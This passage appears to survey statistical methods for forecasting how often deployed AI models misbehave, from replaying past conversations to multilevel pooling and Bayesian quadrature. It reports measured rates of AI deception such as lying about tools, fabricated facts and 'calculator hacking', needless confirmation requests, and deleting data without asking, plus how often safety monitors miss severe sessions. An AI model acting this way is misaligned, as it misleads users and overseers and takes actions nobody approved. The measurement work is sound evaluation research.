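Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The researchers compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One was to use OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

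The easiest thing to forecast is whether a rate will go up or down. The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. But a developer learns which rates have changed this much only after release. Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the replays were right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

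The replays also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for the assumption that the rates would not change. The table shows the rates for seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

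| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

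Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replays would beat a forecast of "same rate as last time", but the data did not support it. Their score measures how surprising the observed count is under each forecast, and it gives more weight to common failures. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Their loss on fabricated facts cancelled their gain on lying about tools. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. The replay forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

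The replays had smaller errors than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can hardly rely on the old rate alone for a release decision, because it always predicts no change, but these results are a reason not to discard it.

The evidence that replays beat the difficult prompts on rates is weaker than the direction scores suggest. Replays gave the closer estimate in 6 of 9 categories. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, which gave a p-value of 0.13 for the comparison. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They say this last figure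 does not count as confirmation.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour was tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so the result is weak evidence about how well the audit would detect others.

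### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a third measurement. After GPT-5.4's release, they replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

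forecast / observed rate = (forecast / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / observed rate)

The numerator and denominator of the first ratio use the same model and test environment, and differ only in how the conversations open. In the second ratio, the openings come from the same deployment, and the only difference is between the test environment and the real one. Because the ratios are multiplied, an error that makes one too high can partly hide an error that makes the other too low.

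The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance does not plausibly explain the miss. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, and in that many we would expect 70 cases at the observed rate and three or four at the predicted rate.

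Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a reply can depend on what a web search returns at that moment. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so a poor imitation of the browser would probably distort it.

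The small contribution from the conversation openings is encouraging, but the test was easy in this respect. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March, and the product and users were much the same. Even so, the researchers think they should have used only the newest conversations, because many rates drifted within a single deployment.

OpenAI has kept using the method, and its later reports show how hard it is to remove the second kind of error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes pre-release forecasts and warns that they sometimes had significant biases. The forecasts also describe the model without the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower. For the next model, OpenAI checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median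 error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be explained by chance.

OpenAI now compares one replay with another rather than with real traffic. If the simulation understates both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is still right. In the data of Williams and colleagues, for instance, replays put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were much higher, at 56.0 and 63.4, but the small size of the change came out about right. This comparison fails if the simulation distorts the two models' rates differently, as it might if one model uses tools more.

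The company could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. This is a serious gap because the method's main advantage is that anyone with the data can score its forecasts afterwards.

### Agents that change files and call other systems

Replaying an agent's session is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other systems, and many of these calls change something. The developer usually cannot restore everything to its earlier state. They also cannot run an untested model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

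Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on four things:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
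- a database of past calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real end of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, where 50% would mean it was guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones.

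The second result matters more for forecasting, because a session can look real and still give the model fewer opportunities to misbehave. The original session also helps the simulator less as the new model's behavior diverges from the old one's, so realism may be lowest where the new model behaves most differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated version won less often in later tests, with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 42.6% for its successor.

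Some evidence suggests that the forecasts hold up anyway. OpenAI predicted from the simulation that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. It then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real sessions. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks with both the new GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions as severe, against 73 of Sol's. The sample contains only tasks whose files OpenAI could recover, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' work is a poor guide to how customers use the models.

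### Public conversations as a substitute for private ones

The best data for this method belong to the companies that the public might want to check, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers had offered people free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their chats published.

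The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outside auditors also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which helps OpenAI's grader distinguish a lie from a mistake. Without the reasoning, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

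Forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate for some kinds of misbehaviour than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran a similar analysis with two more models, found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool results, that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks. This is to be expected, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not to assess a coding agent.

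Anyone can run any company's model on public conversations, which isn't possible with private ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of those models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes test scenarios, and the two sets of results ordered them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. Everyday conversations may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or the Petri ranking may mostly reflect everyday faults.

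### New uses and rare failures

Old conversations contain only the kinds of requests people have already made. If a new model can run a company's accounts and its predecessor could not, there are no past requests of that kind to replay, and a larger sample of old traffic does not help. Williams and colleagues make the same point about new tools and other sudden changes in what a model can do.

One response is to simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on synthetic customers played by a language model, with simulated responses from the bank's systems. For four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, the paper compares 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones. The simulated and real failure scores rose and fell together, but four versions are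 few for judging a correlation, and two of the paper's contributors work for the company that sells the simulator. The bank uses the method to decide which versions to try on real customers, not to forecast exact rates. This limited use is appropriate because synthetic customers are not a random sample of any real population, and the standard error for a random sample doesn't measure how far they differ from real customers.

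A sample of real use can miss rare failures even if use never changes. OpenAI estimates that its experiments cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure.

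OpenAI's monitor gave none of the 54,218 replayed GPT-6 Astra tasks its highest severity level, which is for harmful actions that form part of a broader plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such flags on tasks like these is below about one in 18,000. An organisation that ran 100,000 tasks a day could still see five such flags a day.

The bound also assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*), so missing half the cases doubles the bound. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 and found that it caught nearly all of 21 clearly severe sessions but only 69% of 63 borderline ones. OpenAI has no confirmed real case at the highest level on which to measure *r*.

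False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate will be 10 per 100,000 even for a model that never misbehaves. That is higher than the rate observed for several categories in the GPT-5.4 study. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. People would have to check the flagged replies and some of the unflagged ones.

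Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could find rarer failures by oversampling conversations where they expect trouble, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. The developer needs some idea of where the trouble lies, and the method cannot reveal a failure that none of the old conversations would trigger.

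## Second view: pool results across groups

Most test results do not come from a random sample of real use. A developer may have 1,000 runs on medical questions, ten on legal ones, and a set of agent tasks that another organisation designed. On the pooling view, the developer can still use all of this, because groups with plenty of data help estimate the others and reweighting corrects for the difference between the test mix and real use.

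This has two advantages over replaying old conversations. It can cover a kind of use that no earlier model had, as long as someone has written tests for it. The developer can also reweight the same group failure rates to estimate the overall rate for a second product with different users.

### Groups within groups

Test results are nested, with answers grouped by prompt, prompts by task, and tasks by benchmark. Rerunning one prompt adds less information than running new prompts, so an analysis that treats every run as independent will overstate its precision.

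A multilevel, or hierarchical, model allows for separate variation at each level. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) proposed a general framework of this kind in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They proposed it because advanced evaluations often have a nested structure and cost so much to run that each level may have little data. The accompanying package fits such models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing software. The package's documentation advises people to explore their data and understand the candidate models before using it.

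The main assumption is that the units within a group are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect one unit to fail more often than another. The units can still have very different failure rates.

Pooling treats the items in a group as exchangeable, whereas the spatial method uses the distances between them. If one group holds all medical questions, a result on aspirin counts as equally informative about ibuprofen and eye surgery. An analyst who disagrees can split the group or add the known difference to the statistical model as a predictor. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* forms its groups from the prompts' embeddings, which brings it closer to the mapping view.

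### How partial pooling works

An analyst could estimate every group from its own data alone. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this for single prompts, giving each prompt its own prior and updating it only with runs of that prompt. This suits their aim of describing a fixed benchmark, for example by its lowest pass rate on any prompt. But the results on one prompt then don't affect the estimate for another, and they provide no estimate for prompts outside the benchmark.

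At the other extreme, the analyst could ignore the groups and use one overall rate for all of them. Partial pooling lies in between. A simple version appears in Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. Written for failures, the estimate for a group with *s* failures in *n* runs is

(κ*m* + *s*) / (κ + *n*)

where *m* is the average failure rate in other groups and κ is the number of runs that this outside information is worth. The group's own data get a weight of *n*/(κ + *n*), which approaches 1 as the runs accumulate.

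Suppose the other groups fail 4% of the time on average. The table compares two values of κ.

| Group | Failures / runs | Own rate | Estimate with κ = 50 | Estimate with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 1 / 10 | 10% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Travel questions | 0 / 10 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Medical questions | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | 9.7% | 10.0% |

The legal and medical groups have the same observed failure rate, but pooling with κ = 50 halves the legal estimate and hardly changes the medical one. This is because 100 failures in 1,000 runs are strong evidence that medical questions are unusually risky, while the legal group's one failure in ten runs is only weak evidence of unusual risk.

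A full multilevel model estimates κ, or an equivalent parameter, from how much the groups differ. In this example, the standard deviation of true failure rates between groups is 2.7 percentage points if κ = 50 and 11 points if κ = 2. With only three or four groups, we can't tell from the data which value of κ is closer to the truth.

Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can increase the error for a group that really is unusual. If legal questions do fail 10% of the time, the pooled estimate of 5% is worse than the raw one. A developer looking for the most dangerous kind of request should therefore be wary of strong pooling in groups with few runs.

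Ergun and colleagues' findings suggest that results from distant groups may do little to improve an estimate. They used 17.7 million public test results to set the starting estimate for 79 pairs of an AI system and a benchmark, then updated it with up to 31 results from each pair. Over that whole range, this did no better than starting every pair at 50%: the average squared error was 0.2003 with the public results and 0.1996 without them. When they gave the outside information the weight of 32 runs instead of two, the error rose to 0.2288. This was a weak test of pooling between closely related groups, though, because for 46 of the 79 pairs they had too few results for the same system on other benchmarks and used a general average instead.

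### Estimating long runs from five attempts

Pooling has done better where the groups are tasks from one benchmark. A model that fails a task 2% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding in all of five runs, so a tester who sees five successes can't conclude that the model never fails the task. The chance of it succeeding in all of sixty runs is only 30%.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits one distribution of success rates to all the tasks in a benchmark. This is either a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, or a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. The paper uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a model succeeds on all of its next 60 attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one failure.

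The test covered 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, each with 80 recorded attempts per task, and the method received only five of those attempts. The table shows the average error in percentage points over this measure and a related one, both at 60 attempts.

| Data | Tasks per benchmark | Error without pooling | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
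| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

On one set of 30 mathematics problems, the 95% intervals contained the figure from all 80 attempts for each of 20 models, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct counting once the tester has as many attempts per task as there would be in the period of interest. The method is for extrapolating beyond the data, and here it extrapolates well from 5 attempts to 60. But for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

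### A model for agents and their scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks to find out how much an agent's result depends on factors other than the task. Of these, 29,923 come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results on nine benchmarks, with 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (A model run at two settings for how long it reasons counts as two models.) The rest come from 13 benchmarks in the Harbor Index, a smaller collection whose data the paper fits separately as a check.

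Each run either succeeds or fails. The statistical model for the nine benchmarks is

log-odds of success = μ + benchmark + task + model + scaffold + interactions

where μ is an overall average. Every other term is a random effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the data determine. Partial pooling happens through these distributions: a model with few runs gets an effect close to zero, and a model with many runs gets an effect close to what its own results suggest.

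An interaction describes a combination that does better or worse than expected from its parts. For example, if one model works especially well with one scaffold, the model × scaffold term measures the extra performance. The fitted standard deviations on the log-odds scale were as follows.

| Effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39–4.21 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25–2.58 |
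| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Task × model | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.69 | 0.06–1.43 |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Benchmark × model | 0.52 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |

The odds of success are about twice as high for a model one standard deviation better than average, and eleven times as high for a task one standard deviation easier than average. The estimates of scaffold effects are imprecise because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark.

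### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy and colleagues interpret these variances with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study how far a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. The theory requires the evaluator to say what they want to compare. Differences between those things count as signal, and whatever else could change their order counts as noise. Reliability is then

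signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

and it runs from 0 to 1. An evaluator choosing between complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, counts the scaffold's contribution as signal. To an evaluator who wants to know which model is better whatever the scaffold, a lucky match between model and scaffold is noise. The table gives the reliability for both purposes, and for ranking models if the benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind.

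| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Complete systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
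| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The same results can rank complete systems almost perfectly (0.935 to 0.994) and the models inside them poorly (0.148 to 0.841). A developer who will release one product with one scaffold can rely on the higher figures, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark, but one who sells access to a model and lets customers build their own scaffolds has to rely on the lower figures.

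Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, given the same tasks. The estimated agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

A release decision usually depends on a model's level of risk rather than its rank. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores misleading as measures of level. When Hardy and colleagues count such shifts as noise, reliability falls on all nine benchmarks and is close to zero on several. They conclude that these data cannot support reliable absolute scores for models.

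Unlike a margin of error, reliability depends on how much the models differ from one another. If every model had the same failure rate, reliability would be zero no matter how precisely that rate was measured. Some of the low figures may therefore reflect how similar current models are. The benchmarks measure whether agents complete their tasks, and the variances could be quite different for harmful behaviour.

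### Why more tasks stop helping

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Suppose an evaluator runs each model on *t* tasks with *a* scaffolds, using the same tasks and scaffolds for every model, and averages the results on the log-odds scale. The average for one model contains

- the model's own effect, which is the signal
- the average of *a* model × scaffold effects, with variance σ²(model × scaffold)/*a*
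- the average of *t* task × model effects, with variance σ²(task × model)/*t*
- the average of *ta* leftover terms for the separate runs, with variance σ²(run)/(*ta*)

It also contains the effects of the tasks and scaffolds themselves, but these are the same for every model and cannot change the ranking. The reliability is therefore

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/*a* + σ²(task × model)/*t* + σ²(run)/(*ta*)]

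As *t* grows without limit, both terms with *t* in the denominator go to zero. What remains is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/*a*]

which is below 1 for any finite number of scaffolds. More tasks make the evaluator surer of how well each model works with these scaffolds, but provide no information about how it would work with others.

For instance, if the variances are 1 for models, 1 for model × scaffold, 2 for task × model and 3.3 for single runs, then 50 tasks and two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.64. Using 500 tasks raises it only to 0.66, while using ten scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.87. On the nine real benchmarks, the largest gain in reliability from unlimited tasks was 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, which tests agents on airline customer service.

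The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, a model's unusually good or bad performance on one benchmark is noise, and only more benchmarks can average it out. With the number of tasks fixed, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when they come from nine. The corresponding formula gives similar values, 0.45 and 0.73, when applied to the fitted standard deviations with one scaffold and 126 tasks. With one scaffold, reliability would not rise above about 0.82 however many benchmarks were added.

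Spreading the tasks across benchmarks also saves money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

As a check, they compared their estimated model effects with results on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 when they used each model's plain average score. The estimated effects did better on all four benchmarks, but three shared only six or seven models with the main data, and no single comparison was conclusive.

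### From groups to a deployment

A multilevel model produces a failure rate for each group. Poststratification combines these rates into one for the whole deployment, using the same weighted average as the sampling view but over groups instead of single prompts.

Suppose half of a developer's test prompts come from red teamers, but requests of that kind make up only 1% of real use. The model fails on 20% of the red teamers' prompts and 0.1% of the rest.

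| Part of the test | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of use | Adds to raw rate | Adds to reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.00% | 0.20% |
| Other prompts | 0.1% | 50% | 99% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Total | | | | about 10% | about 0.3% |

The raw rate overstates this deployment's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. The 1% of requests that resemble the red-team prompts account for two-thirds of the failures, so the overall rate is sensitive to that share. If that share were 2%, the overall rate would be 0.5%.

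The weights also affect how the developer should divide the test runs. If each half of the test had 1,000 runs, the ordinary prompts would contribute about eight times as much to the standard error as the red-team prompts, because ordinary prompts represent almost all of the use. For estimating this average, the best split would give the red-team prompts about 11% of the runs, which is still far more than their share of use.

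Real deployments need finer groups than these. Twenty topics, ten languages and five products make 1,000 combinations, and a few hundred test prompts would leave most of them empty. Statistical agencies have the same problem in small area estimation, the branch of survey research that produces figures for places or groups with few respondents. A common solution is multilevel regression and poststratification. The analyst fits a multilevel model with effects for topic, language and product, and uses it to predict the rate in every combination, including the empty ones. The analyst then averages the predictions, weighting each by its combination's share of the population.

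The adjustment can be large. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses a Twitter survey in which 46% of 4,364 women had kept their surname when they married a man. After adjusting for age, education, state and decade of marriage, the paper estimates 29% for the United States as a whole. Raking, an older method that weights respondents until each characteristic matches its known population total, gives 26%.

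Giordano and colleagues state two assumptions that carry over directly to AI. Within each combination, the tested units must give the same average result as the units in the target population, and every combination in the target population must have a chance of appearing in the sample. Red-team prompts can easily violate the first assumption, because testers may pick the prompts in each group on which they expect the model to fail. They also found that their multilevel model left a poor match on the combination of education and decade of marriage, for which it had no interaction term. An evaluator who models topic and language separately could likewise miss a problem with medical questions in one language.

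Even a huge test set needs good weights. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues review the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and having the outcome of interest. If a sample contains a fraction *f* of the population and this correlation is ρ, the sample is worth about *f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²) randomly chosen units. With three million responses from a population of 300 million, a correlation of 0.005 makes the sample worth about 400 random responses. Poststratification corrects the part of the correlation that comes from differences between groups, but not the part within groups.

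### When the developer knows only part of the mix

A developer may know the share of use for each topic and for each language, but not for each combination of the two. Privacy rules often create the same gap in census data. The usual remedy is to assume that the characteristics are independent, or to estimate the relation between them from a survey.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates compatible with the known totals. The estimate is a weighted sum, and each known total is a linear constraint on the weights, so linear programming finds both limits exactly. The developer can add other facts as constraints, such as a maximum share for some combination.

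For example, suppose 10% of requests are medical and 10% are in a language the model handles badly. The failure rates are 20% for medical questions in that language, 1% for requests with only one of these features, and 0.1% for the rest. If no requests have both features, the overall failure rate is 0.28%. If all the medical requests are in that language, it is 2.1%. Assuming independence gives 0.46%, which is close to the lower limit, and a reader who saw only this estimate would not know that the rate could be four times as high.

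The width of the bounds depends on the interaction. If the two separate increases added, medical questions in the weak language would fail 1.9% of the time, and the overall rate would be 0.28% whatever the overlap. But a statistical model that adds effects on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds instead, and predicts a failure rate of about 9% for the combination. The bounds then run from 0.28% to 1.0%, even though the statistical model has no interaction term.

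Marbach tried the method on four Swiss referendums, using census data on age, gender and education together with each party's vote share in the 26 cantons. The bounds were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four, even the worst choice of estimates within the bounds had a smaller mean squared error than the standard estimate, which weights by the census data alone. When Marbach added interactions between party and the other characteristics, the bounds became much wider.

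The bounds cover uncertainty about the mix, but not about the failure rates. To include both, Marbach solves the problem again for each draw from the posterior distribution of the rates. Marbach also suggests that the upper or lower limit alone may be suitable as a worst case. For a release decision, the upper limit is the natural one to report.

### Benchmarks are not random draws

Critics of pooling can object that benchmarks aren't a random sample. Researchers build benchmarks based on their interests and what they can score. There is no list of possible benchmarks to sample from, so the variance between benchmarks seems to describe a population that doesn't exist.

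Defenders can answer that exchangeability describes the analyst's knowledge and does not require a random draw. An analyst who cannot say in advance which benchmarks will be harder can reasonably treat them alike. Hardy and colleagues make a limited claim of this kind, that their results apply to benchmarks and scaffolds like those in the data. They warn that this does not make any benchmark representative of real use.

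Pooling does not help with faults that all benchmarks share. If every benchmark maker prefers tasks that a program can score, averaging over more benchmarks gives a more precise estimate for that kind of task but no information about other kinds. Benchmarks are also not interchangeable in practice. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models unusually well.

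Even if the available benchmarks were a random sample, they would provide little information about the success rate on a new one. According to the fitted model, an average AI model with an average scaffold succeeds about 12% of the time on a typical task from a typical benchmark. Given the standard deviation of 2.45 between benchmarks, 95% of new benchmarks would have a corresponding success rate between 0.1% and 95%. Pooling across benchmarks is therefore much better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will fail in a new setting.

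To limit the damage from a bad assumption, an analyst can use other groups to make an estimate more precise but not to determine its average. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, do this for evaluations where an automated grader scores every answer and people check only a few. They use the other tasks to learn how the grader's scores relate to human judgements, apply that relation to the task of interest, and correct the remaining average error using only that task's human labels. If the tasks are unlike each other, the interval becomes wider but, with enough labels, still contains the true value as often as it should. They also prove that, with many labels, the other tasks help only if the relation between grader and human scores is not a straight line.

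The objection is weaker when the groups are kinds of request within one deployment. The developer can then list all the groups and count how often each occurs, so the groups don't have to represent a wider population. The developer still has to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups, and proponents of the profile view think a single number obscures that judgement. If pooling has changed the estimate for an important group by a lot, the developer can run more tests in that group until the estimate depends mostly on the group's own data.

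## Third view: place prompts on a map and interpolate

Pooling ignores which prompts within a group are most alike. On the mapping view, a developer can use this information by locating each prompt by its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If similar prompts also fail at similar rates, a failure on one prompt should raise the estimated failure rate for its neighbours and hardly change it for distant prompts.

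The main advantage of a map is that the developer may need far fewer tests. If the true failure rate is 20%, an estimate from a random sample of 16 prompts has a standard error of 10 percentage points. On a map, each of the 16 results also provides information about nearby prompts. The developer doesn't have to draw boundaries between groups, and can estimate the failure rate on a prompt from yesterday's traffic without running the model on it. Computing the prompt's embedding takes far less work than generating and grading an answer. The map can also show where failures are concentrated and where another test would reduce the uncertainty most.

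### Bayesian quadrature is block prediction

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on prompt *x*, and *p*(*x*) the frequency of *x* in real use. The target is

*S* = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

Bayesian quadrature describes *f* with a Gaussian process and works out the distribution of *S* that follows. This is the block average from spatial statistics, with the deployment distribution *p*(*x*) in place of equal weight for every part of the area. In practice, the developer draws *M* prompts from real use and, after *t* tests, calculates

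mean of *S* = (1/*M*) Σ *μ*ₜ(*x*ⱼ)

variance of *S* = (1/*M*²) Σ Σ *k*ₜ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₗ)

Here *μ*ₜ(*x*) is the predicted failure probability at *x*, and *k*ₜ(*x*, *x*′) is the covariance that remains between prompts *x* and *x*′ after accounting for the test results. Gelfand and colleagues used the same kind of average for Atlanta, but with points spread evenly over the land.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ProEval, a system for applying this method to AI models. In their paper *ProEval* (2026), they trace the method to papers by O'Hagan in 1991 and by Ghahramani and Rasmussen in 2002.

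### How ProEval works

ProEval scores each answer 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a starting estimate for each prompt, and a covariance between prompts, from earlier test results.
2. Find the untested prompt whose result would reduce the variance of *S* the most.
3. Run the model on that prompt, grade the answer and update the predictions for all the other prompts.
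4. Repeat until the budget runs out, and report the mean of *S*.

In the second step, the reduction in variance from testing prompt *x* is

*c*(*x*)² / (*k*ₜ(*x*, *x*) + σ²)

where *c*(*x*) is the average covariance between *x* and all the prompts in the block, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single pass or fail. The rule favours prompts whose results tend to rise and fall with those of many others. Like the variance of a block average, the reduction doesn't depend on the test results, so the developer can choose a whole batch of prompts in advance.

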